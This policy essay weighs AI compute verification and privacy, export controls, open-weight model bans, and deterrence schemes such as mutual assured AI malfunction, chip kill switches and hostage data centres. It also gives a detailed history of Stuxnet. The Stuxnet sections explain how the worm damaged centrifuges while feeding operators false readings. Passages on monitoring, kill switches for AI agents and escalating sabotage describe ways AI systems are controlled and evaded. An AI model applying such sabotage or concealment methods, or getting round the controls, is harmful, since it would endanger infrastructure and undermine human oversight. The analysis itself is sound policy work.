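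The system also conflicts with zero data retention, because a company would have to keep conversations for as long as inspectors might ask about them. Although the system is designed to hide Americans' conversations from Chinese inspectors, it could create an archive that the American government could demand. If inspectors had to choose their samples within minutes, the company could delete everything else almost immediately, and that deadline might matter more to users than the cryptography.

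Zero-knowledge proofs might make the secure computer unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules and reveal nothing else about it. But in small experiments, producing one has taken more than a million times as long as the original calculation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats them as a second option that engineers might adopt once the technology matures.

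Two simpler checks would reveal even less, and neither would show what anyone has typed. In the first, a trusted server verifies a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take no more than 10 milliseconds there and back, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. In the second, called attestation, the chip sends a signed hash of the program it is running, which an inspector can compare with a list of approved programs.

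Classifiers are much more intrusive. A classifier is an AI that reads every conversation and alerts people only to banned work, such as building a biological weapon. Plan A would use classifiers even where operators kept no records. No person would ever read most users' messages, but whoever controlled the classifier could give it new things to look for.

Most of the equipment for checking what chips are doing is not ready. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people working on the problem had mostly agreed on a minimum viable product and were finishing papers on its design. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* called for demonstrations and pilot projects, and did not settle whether an optical signal would need amplification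 after being split.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes three ways to be confident that a data centre is not secretly doing much training, but its author knew of no prototype good enough for any of them. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that nobody can build up the results of training. When the engineering firm Amodo Design tried to provably wipe a rack of chips, this took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Removing the storage drives from the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes, which is still too slow.

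### Who could change the rules

MIRI's agreement would give control to a council that initially consisted of the US and China. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could immediately change the training limits, the size at which owners had to register a cluster, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

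This arrangement would make it hard for either country to turn the inspections against the other, but it would not protect citizens from a change that both governments wanted. Scher and colleagues suggest further safeguards, including limits on the inspectors' authority and more transparency, and want checks to be "narrowly scoped when possible". But they would also allow less intrusive inspections of sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, so the agencies best equipped to spy on citizens might face the least scrutiny.

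The equipment itself might be easy to redirect. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calls its design "a versatile platform for a wide variety of verification goals". The system could detect training, but it could also check that a data centre was running only approved models and that nobody was using them for blacklisted purposes. A government could add "organising an illegal strike" to the blacklist without installing any new hardware.

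A slow connection between chips makes training harder for everybody, so a government can't use it to single out strikers or any other group. Governments could make monitoring much harder to abuse by relying on physical limits like this wherever they work, and examining conversations only where nothing else works.

### American export rules

American rules on AI chips are still much closer to counting than to reading. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists five requirements that he says the Trump administration imposed on chipmakers in January 2026. They must:

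- identify their customers
- show that those customers identify their own customers
- certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government
- certify the physical security of their customers' customers
- have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported.

These requirements are narrower than his list makes them sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse to license exports of these chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows it to consider each application separately if the exporter meets certain conditions. The rule covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or less advanced chips.

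The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* confirms that the conditions include outside testing, customer checks and safeguards on remote access. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the testing must take place in the United States and that BIS still presumes it will refuse requests to re-export the chips to China from another country.

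The rule is weak evidence for Alexander's view that people accept this sort of regulation without complaint. It relaxed an existing restriction and did not require American data centres to register or accept inspectors, so Americans had little reason to feel watched.

The US government has also become interested in where exported chips end up. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on export-controlled chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported location verification. But *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* points out that a company could legally install a large cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia and rent it to almost anyone. A location check would show only that the chips were still in Malaysia.

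To close the gap, a government would have to find out who was renting the chips, and then perhaps what they were doing with them. Each step would have a sensible justification, but a government that began by counting chips would end up watching the people who use them.

### Losing open-weight models

People who do not trust any AI service can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030.

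Alexander admits in Astral Codex Ten that this is a real loss of freedom, although nobody would search people's computers for old models. He doubts companies would keep giving models away in any case, because the newest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train and a leading model in 2030 might cost $10 billion.

The critic of the plan's privacy rules pointed out that open-weight models also let medium-sized companies run AI on their own servers and people choose services that specialise in privacy. Open-weight models may also help people who never use them, as strong encryption does. If many people use private tools, a government cannot treat their use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who starts to fear surveillance can switch to one. This is a good argument because few people know in advance when they will need privacy from their government.

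Plan A relies on competition instead, since published algorithms would help other companies catch up. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. One defender of the plan expects some of these companies to compete on privacy, and European governments to check each other's data centres to protect their own secrets.

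Alexander is less confident, because the American government can order foreign companies to block American users, and they comply. China already blocks many foreign services, so competition between countries would be least useful to people who badly need to escape their own government.

MIRI's halt might leave people with better private alternatives to monitored AI than Plan A would. People could keep using existing open-weight models, with restrictions only on large modifications, and could keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside the monitored data centres. Their models would not fall far behind, since nobody could train a much better one. Under Plan A, existing open-weight models would soon be much weaker than the AIs in monitored data centres.

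The case for the ban is that nobody can add safeguards to a model, or withdraw it, once people have downloaded it. A member of the AI Futures Project said that Plan A would still work without the ban, but agreed that terrorists would probably use open models to engineer pandemics eventually, and hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes. If Buterin's air filters and virus detectors worked well enough, governments would have less reason to take private AI away.

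### What would settle the question

A realistic trial could settle the technical part of the dispute. Engineers could install the taps in a large commercial data centre, then ask one team to train a model there secretly and another to try to extract users' conversations from the monitoring equipment. If both teams failed, governments could no longer say they needed to read conversations to detect training. If inspectors could catch the first team only by reading conversations, the critics would be right that effective monitoring requires mass surveillance.

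The second team should have all the powers of the government that hosts the data centre. Foreign spies are an obvious threat, but so is the host government, which can send police into the building, replace the staff and order the company to keep quiet. The trial should test whether the team could change the blacklist or copy the archive without outsiders noticing.

Governments could run such a trial before creating any new powers over chip owners. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly recommends faster work on verification technology but warns against setting up regulatory machinery that people are likely to misuse.

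A trial could not show whether governments would keep their promises. They could make those promises more credible by letting citizens sue over illegal monitoring and by giving independent groups a veto over changes to the equipment. The promises would be hardest to keep after somebody used a private AI to plan a massacre, because voters might then want the government to read everything.

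## Stuxnet and whether sabotage stays with its first target

Inspectors can check a data centre only if the government there lets them in. A state that fears a rival's project and cannot inspect it might sabotage it instead. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant in the late 2000s. Nobody has found evidence that it broke machinery anywhere else. But the code spread around the world, other attackers could learn from it, and in 2025 the United States and Israel openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz.

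### Natanz and the reasons for attacking it

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while a bomb usually needs about 90%.

A centrifuge enriches uranium, meaning it raises the share of uranium-235, by spinning uranium gas about a thousand times a second. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, so the gas near the middle contains slightly more uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where pipes carry the richer gas to the next stage and the poorer gas back. Each cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The plant could make fuel for power stations or, if Iran enriched the uranium further, material for a bomb.

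Western intelligence services and an Iranian opposition group revealed the secret plant in 2002, according to ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026). Iran has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful.

Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, summarises what journalists have learned about who built Stuxnet. The United States and Israel did most of the work, in an operation called Olympic Games. Israel was pressing for an air strike on Natanz, and President George W. Bush did not want to support one or rely on negotiations alone. He told his staff he needed a third option, and US Strategic Command suggested a cyber operation. Stuxnet was therefore supposed to delay Iran's nuclear programme and persuade Israel not to start a war.

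### How the two versions worked

Iran's centrifuges were easy to damage. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the most detailed public analysis of Stuxnet's code, describes them as an obsolete European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. They broke constantly, but Iran could make them faster than they broke. It also built a protection system that shut off failing centrifuges and released excess gas so the rest of the cascade could keep running.

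The earlier version of Stuxnet, which somebody uploaded to a virus-scanning website in 2007, turned this protection system against the centrifuges. It closed valves so that gas flowed into a cascade but could not get out, and the rising pressure strained the rotors. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it played to the control room in a loop. The code was designed to stop before the pressure destroyed hundreds of machines at once, because Iranian engineers would then have discovered the cause fairly easily.

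A simpler version followed in 2009. It changed the speed of the rotors about once a month. One attack set them to spin at 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes, instead of the usual 63,000. The stress on a rotor rises with the square of its speed, so this would have increased the stress by about 80% (1.34² ≈ 1.8). The next attack slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

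Langner found that the 2009 version of Stuxnet, unlike the earlier one, did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the plant's control program during an attack, so the stored readings stopped updating. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a frozen reading looked healthy. Staff might have heard the machines slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

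In both versions, the attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a study by the security company Symantec, likewise concluded that the worm was meant to reprogram industrial equipment and hide the changes from the operators.

The code also checked what equipment it had reached. The pressure attack ran only on a particular Siemens controller with a configuration that matched Natanz. The speed attack ran only if there were enough frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, from an Iranian or a Finnish manufacturer. On any other computer, Stuxnet could copy itself but would not damage machinery.

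Stuxnet's selectivity made it safer for everyone else, but it also made the attack easier for Iran to escape. If Iran changed the number of centrifuges in a cascade, as it later did, the pressure attack would stop working. A saboteur whose target keeps changing therefore has a reason to write less selective code.

### How much it delayed Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz, so outsiders could look for signs of damage. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a report from the Institute for Science and International Security, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed in November 2009. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% might fail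 in a normal year, or only about 220 in three months.

Albright and colleagues wrote that faulty parts could also have caused the breakages, and they could not confirm that Natanz used the converters that the code targeted. They also found that the plant's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly in the same months, though it stayed well below what the centrifuges should have produced.

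Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and inconclusive. The IAEA's figures showed that the plant's performance had improved every year, including while Stuxnet was supposedly breaking its machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she accepted that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet but thought it "evident that there was no setback during that period". She also suggested that Iran had benefited, because its engineers became more cautious while the rest of the world wrongly believed the programme was in trouble.

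Other estimates are much higher. Langner thought that Stuxnet had set Iran back about two years, and the security company Kaspersky Lab suggested five or more.

Barzashka could be right about the plant's output even if Iran lost 1,000 centrifuges. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve, so it could replace broken machines quickly. The disagreement is about how fast production would have grown without Stuxnet, which nobody can observe. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. That growth is hard to reconcile with a five-year delay, and a delay of a few months seems more likely than one of two years.

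### Whether sabotage favours the strong

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2013 that Stuxnet suggests cyber weapons "marginally enhance the power of stronger over weaker actors". When Stuxnet became public, many commentators had expected such weapons to let weak countries and small groups hurt powerful ones. Few organisations could have built Stuxnet. Langner thinks its makers must have tested it on a working copy of an Iranian cascade filled with real uranium gas.

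In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, Lindsay writes that the Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That figure excluded what the intelligence agencies had already spent on staff and equipment. Iran spent much less on defence. It had left default passwords in place, and after Stuxnet was discovered, security experts around the world gave it fixes for free.

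Lindsay also thinks the need for secrecy limits what a saboteur can achieve. The attackers had to keep the damage small to avoid discovery, and they could not have used Stuxnet as a threat, because Iran would have fixed the weakness as soon as it knew about it. Slayton's cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) similarly found that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical equipment instead of information networks.

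This is good evidence that secret sabotage is a poor way to rule people. A ruler has to tell people what will happen if they disobey, but a saboteur who makes a specific threat gives the target a chance to prepare. Still, a government that had already wrecked one plant could make a vague threat and expect others to believe it. Lindsay and Slayton also wrote before AI could do much of the skilled work involved. If AI makes such operations cheap, more attackers will be able to carry them out without a superpower's budget, though they will still need secrecy.

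### What got out

The earlier version of Stuxnet spread slowly. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, it could reach a new computer only inside the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and through USB sticks, and eventually infected about 100,000 computers. Maclean (2010) reported in *Cyber attack appears to target Iran, says Symantech* that 60% of the infected computers were in Iran. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* traced a sample of 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

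Contractors probably carried Stuxnet from one client to the next on their laptops, and it spread abroad through companies' private connections. Langner shows that the popular story, in which a programming mistake let the worm escape from Natanz onto the internet, is technically impossible. Infected machines sent their details back to the attackers, so the attackers seem to have expected the worm to spread and may have hoped it would lead them to secret nuclear sites.

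The attackers could not call Stuxnet off. Its code contained no command for removing it from an infected controller, and in August 2010 Iran cut the connection to the servers that the attackers had used to monitor and update it. However, it was programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

Even so, about 100,000 infections produced no known damage to machinery outside Natanz. The American oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network and reported no harm. Stuxnet is a strong example for people who believe engineers can limit what dangerous tools do, since its limits worked even after the builders lost control of the code.

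The limits did not stop others from studying the code. Langner writes that the attack was highly specific but its tactics were "generic". He says power stations and chemical plants would be much easier targets than Natanz because they use standard equipment from a few suppliers. Albright and colleagues warned in 2010 that a hostile country might adapt Stuxnet to shut down a power grid.

Criminals soon reused one of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had exploited. Kaspersky Lab found that attacks on this flaw were still among the most common in 2016, though Microsoft had fixed it six years earlier.

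The link to later attacks on machinery is weaker. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and in 2017 others tampered with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Both attacks resemble what Langner feared. But nobody has shown that either group used code from Stuxnet, and the basic idea had been public since at least 2007, when CNN broadcast an American government test in which a cyber attack wrecked a generator.

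Stuxnet's builders, or people close to them, probably reused their own work too. In 2011 researchers in Budapest discovered Duqu, a spying program so similar to Stuxnet that Symantec thought whoever wrote it must have had Stuxnet's source code. Kaspersky Lab found a later version in 2015 and linked some of its infections to places where diplomats had negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme. If these links are right, somebody went from sabotaging Iran's centrifuges to spying on people who were trying to limit them through negotiation.

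### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a much less selective tool. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built it to break into computers through a flaw in Windows, and reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

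In May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked people's files and demanded a ransom. British hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed in June. It began in Ukraine, in an update to popular tax software, and spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords to move between computers, so it could have done serious harm without EternalBlue, though probably less.

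The theft of EternalBlue harmed far more people than the escape of Stuxnet, mainly because EternalBlue could break into almost any unpatched Windows computer and deliver whatever malware a thief chose. Stuxnet's sabotage code could damage equipment only in a plant much like Natanz.

A sabotage tool usually needs both a way into computers and instructions for what to do there. Stuxnet's instructions were narrow, but it got in through flaws that many other computers shared, so criminals could reuse them. An agency that wants to keep such a flaw usable has to leave it unrepaired in everyone's computers, including those in its own country's hospitals.

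### Iran's response

Aanonsen reports that cyber defence and attack became priorities for Iran's security services after Stuxnet. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased the data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. From late 2011 to 2013, attackers also flooded the websites of American banks with so much traffic that customers could not use them. The US Justice Department later charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks and said they had worked for companies connected to the Iranian state.

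The best evidence of a connection is an NSA briefing from April 2013, which *The Intercept* published two years later. It described the attacks on banks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. It also suggested that Iran had learned from an attack on its own oil industry in April 2012, in which a different program erased data. Shamoon may therefore have been modelled on that attack rather than on Stuxnet.

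Iran also had other reasons to build up its cyber forces. It had faced mass protests in 2009, and Iranian hackers had briefly taken over Twitter's home page that December, months before anyone discovered Stuxnet. Western sanctions were hurting its economy by 2012. Stuxnet probably sped up the buildup and gave Iran a reason to retaliate, but Iran would very likely have built these forces anyway.

### From centrifuges to a country's power grid

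American planners also prepared for cyberattacks beyond Natanz. In February 2016 the *New York Times* and the documentary *Zero Days* revealed Nitro Zeus, a plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and a war began. Thousands of military and intelligence staff reportedly worked on it, and they placed hidden software in Iranian networks to prepare. The government shelved the plan after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015.

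Nitro Zeus would have cut off electricity to a great many Iranians who had nothing to do with uranium. But this war plan was never carried out, and work on it seems to have begun while Stuxnet was still running, so it does not show that a narrow operation gradually grew into a broad one. It does show that using code aimed at a few thousand centrifuges did not stop the same government from preparing, at the same time, to sabotage a country of more than 70 million people.

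The campaign against the nuclear programme also became more violent. In July 2020 an explosion badly damaged a centrifuge factory at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. A second attack, again probably by Israel, followed in April 2021. Five days later, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level ever, and its president called this a response to the attack.

Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. Goldston measured this work in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. By May 2025 Iran had put about 55,330 units into its 60% uranium and needed only 564 more, about 1%, to bring all of it to 90%.

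On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. RUSI's *Will Iran Get the Bomb?* (2025) concluded that the attacks had set back but not eliminated Iran's ability to build a weapon.

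A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June the US and Iran drafted a memorandum that would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The ceasefire was collapsing by 8 July (Turse, 2026, *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles*). A month later, experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% to make up to ten bombs after further processing.

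By November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium and that its only inspections in the previous quarter were at an undamaged power station. The agency also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

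Too much happened in the 15 years between Stuxnet's discovery and the bombing to blame Stuxnet for these wars: Iran signed the 2015 agreement, President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, Iran began to abandon its limits a year later, and Iran and Israel attacked each other directly in 2024. Some scholars whom Aanonsen discusses would even say Stuxnet helped keep the peace, because cyber attacks can relieve pressure on leaders to use ordinary military force. If Stuxnet did prevent an Israeli strike around 2009, it may have saved many lives.

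Acton (2017) argues the opposite in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions*. Because cyber weapons put few of the attacker's own people at risk and are likely to kill fewer civilians, leaders may use force when they would otherwise have held back. Both effects are plausible. Stuxnet may have replaced one bombing while making sabotage a normal way to deal with Iran. It delayed Iran's nuclear program only briefly, so its value depended on diplomacy, and the United States left the diplomatic agreement after only three years.

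### The difference between one plant and every AI project

Delaying Natanz was much easier than stopping every AI project would be. The attackers knew where the plant was, and inspectors regularly published how many centrifuges it had. Saboteurs would have neither advantage against a hidden AI project. Even if they had a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 projects, and each attempt was independent, their chance of stopping all 20 would be only 36% (0.95²⁰).

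Deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction would also require saboteurs to keep succeeding, and to find new ways into rivals' systems, for as long as the danger lasted. An attack on a data centre might destroy chips, but the owners could already have copied a trained model to another building, which Iran could not do with its centrifuges. Each attack would help the victims find and repair the weakness it exploited.

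Saboteurs in a hurry would find it hard to be as careful as Stuxnet's builders. Aanonsen describes the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that cyber operations have to trade off speed, intensity and control. Stuxnet took years to prepare and was fairly well controlled, but it did little damage. NotPetya spread across the world in hours and did enormous damage, some of it to the Russian oil company Rosneft. A government that thought a rival was three months from superintelligence would need speed and intensity, so it would probably lose control of its attack.

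Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, thinks this understates what states could do. Cyber operations can hit many systems at once, and their effects can add up. In his view, most have been mild because governments have not been willing to take bigger risks. A government that expected a rival's AI to kill everyone would have a strong reason to take them.

A group trying to stop rival AGI projects would need more general tools than Stuxnet. It could not build and test a replica of every data centre, so it would look for weaknesses that many of them shared, perhaps in their power supplies or cooling systems. Hospitals, water companies and telephone exchanges use some of the same equipment. Code that could disable any data centre would therefore be more useful for coercing a whole population than code written for one plant, and more dangerous if stolen.

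Open attacks would not need secrecy, but they could destroy the cooperation that monitoring requires. Iran's enrichment plants are in ruins, but the IAEA knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the bombing. A country whose data centres had just been bombed would be equally unlikely to tell inspectors where it kept its remaining chips.

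## Standing powers to shut down AI projects

Stuxnet was a secret operation against a single plant. Several proposals would instead give governments a permanent, openly acknowledged power to stop each other's AI projects by sabotage, remote control of chips or bombing data centres. A government with this power can gain from threatening to use it, even if it never does, and every later government inherits the power.

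### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, every state can foresee that its rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance, so none should expect to gain by making one. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the great powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

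Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalating series of attacks that begins with espionage, to learn what a rival is building and where. Covert sabotage comes next. For example, an insider might tamper with training data, or hackers might spoil a training run so that the finished AI performs worse than its makers expected. If that fails, a state might openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power stations. It could then bomb the data centre, though they think this would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, it might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

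To keep deterrence by sabotage stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states tell each other clearly what would provoke each step of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. A remote site would protect people from bombs aimed at the data centre, but not from an attack on a power station that also supplied their town.

MAIM's main attraction is that no state has sole power to shut down AI projects. If the United States and China can each wreck the other's projects, neither can safely try to rule the world with AI. Countries that cannot sabotage others' projects do not get this protection.

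Critics doubt that states would know when to attack, a problem discussed in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A missile launch is easy to detect, but a bid for AI dominance might consist of a new algorithm running in a data centre that has operated for years. A state might miss the dangerous project, or attack a harmless one and start a war. The victim of a cyberattack on a power station would also struggle to tell whether the attacker wanted to stop one AI or was preparing an invasion.

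Governments could also use MAIM as a pretext for attacking rivals. AI Frontiers points out that in national security an "existential threat" can mean a threat to a country's power, even if nobody would die. By that standard a rival's successful AI industry might qualify, and a government losing a trade dispute could wreck its competitor's largest data centre and call it self-defence. Clearer warnings would help prevent honest mistakes but would do little to stop a government that was lying about the threat.

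### Off switches inside chips

Governments that could turn chips off remotely could stop an AI project without hacking or bombing it. The simplest design is a chip that stops when it receives a signed order, but its owner could block the order by disconnecting the building from the network. Designers can avoid this by making the chip run only while it keeps receiving signed permission.

Under the second design, a thief who stole the key for signing permissions could only keep chips running, whereas a stolen key for signing stop orders could be used to shut down every chip. But a fire at the office that sent the permissions might halt every data centre by accident.

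A public dispute about such switches began in 2025, when American politicians wanted Nvidia to build location checks into exported chips. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip it sold in China, contained backdoors, or hidden ways for outsiders to get in. Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that hackers would eventually find any such feature. He also rejected the comparison with phones that can be erased remotely, because a phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

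Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese companies would be unlikely to buy chips that Washington could turn off. Reber's security argument is still good. But he and the Chinese regulator were objecting to a switch that one government might control, and a switch that both governments had designed and inspected would raise different problems.

AI companies are also working on ways to stop their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that no single switch can turn off powerful AI, because it runs on many computers at once. Companies are therefore combining tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and cut off the computers those agents need. A company that can stop only its own agents gains little power over anyone except its customers.

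### Buttons that stop everyone

Under Vitalik Buterin's proposal for pausing AI, whoever ordered a pause could not exempt their own projects. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed a permission every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one data centre running without the rest. Any of the three bodies could halt the world's AI, including its own country's, by refusing to sign.

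Suppose States A and B each produce 100 units of wealth and would each lose 40 without AI chips. A wants a fishing ground that belongs to B and is worth 30 units to either state.

If A has a selective switch, it can stop B's chips and lose only 2, from reduced trade. B would lose 40 by refusing A's demand and 30 by giving in. B has good reason to believe the threat, because A would be risking 2 to gain 30. B therefore hands over the fishing ground, and A can make another demand next year.

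With a symmetric switch, A would lose 40 by punishing B over something worth 30, so B can ignore the threat. But suppose A then spends ten years moving its banks, factories and army onto ordinary computers, so that it would lose only 5 in a shutdown. A can now use the same switch for extortion.

A's losses from pressing the button also affect whether A would use it for its proper purpose. Suppose B might be building an AI that would destroy everything A has, which is worth 100 to A, and A can prevent this by pressing the button. Pressing it benefits A on average if the probability of danger times 100 is greater than those losses.

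| Switch | Cost to A of pressing | Can A extort the fishing ground? | Probability of danger at which A would press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 2 | Yes | Above 2% |
| Symmetric, equal dependence | 40 | No | Above 40% |
| Symmetric, A depends less on AI | 5 | Yes | Above 5% |

A symmetric switch is therefore harder to abuse, but its holder would wait much longer to stop a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction justifies drastic steps, but in this example a government with a symmetric switch would do nothing at that level of risk.

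The example also treats each country as one person. A dictator might not mind if his country lost 40 units, as long as his palace and police kept working. Neither kind of switch would protect his citizens from him.

### Plan A's hostage data centres

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction, which Zvi describes as a version of MAIM. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives an example. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its data centres in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If one country cheated, the other could stop sending permissions and destroy the cheating country's data centres. The cheating country would then retaliate, so both would lose their AI.

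Plan A needs something this drastic because it pauses improvements in AI software while countries keep building data centres. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI would improve itself about five times faster for each tenfold increase in computing power. If the deal collapsed, self-improvement that would once have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25) or less than a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625).

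Unlike Buterin's button, this arrangement lets each country shut down the other's AI without shutting down its own. It is symmetric only as long as both sides can retaliate. If the United States secretly disabled the permission system in its own chips and prepared troops to defend its data centres, it could destroy China's AI and keep its own. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from the places that host its data centres.

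Retaliation might not leave the two sides equal either. Each country would keep in "cold storage" as much computing power as it had before the deal, and nobody would destroy this reserve. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. After mutual destruction the United States would have 80% and China 8%, so the American share would go from less than twice China's to ten times as large. The critic who doubted that Plan A was really a deal worried about the opposite outcome, in which China's economy depends less on AI chips and China could dominate the United States by destroying everyone's. The country that would benefit could change several times before 2040, and each change would create a new opportunity for extortion.

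Forethought is most concerned that nobody would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence makes countries afraid to attack first, but Plan A requires the country that discovers cheating to attack first and then suffer the retaliation. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. The damage would also go far beyond AI services. To stop the other from rebuilding, each side would have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax controls on chip exports, and far more companies would lobby against destruction on this scale.

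Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat of bombing more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies before anyone checked it.

If a third power such as Europe caught up and had some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States could not stop a European project without China's help. Countries that hosted another country's data centres would also be exposed. One commentator whom Zvi quotes could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they were there because Canada was an easy target for the United States. Zvi thinks the voters' opposition would be fairly easy to overcome if Canada made enough money from the data centres.

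Forethought leans towards limiting new chips and factories at first and letting software improve slowly, which would leave less to destroy if the deal failed. But better software could leak to hidden projects, so governments would have more reason to search for them.

### Disagreements short of destruction

Most disputes about AI would be less clear than a secret race to superintelligence. For example, China might consider an American training method too dangerous while American scientists thought it was fine. The critic who raised China's dependence on chips found a great deal in Plan A about how countries could destroy each other's data centres, but almost nothing about how they would settle this kind of dispute. In the scenario, a practice is forbidden if most countries think it unsafe, with more weight given to the views of more powerful countries.

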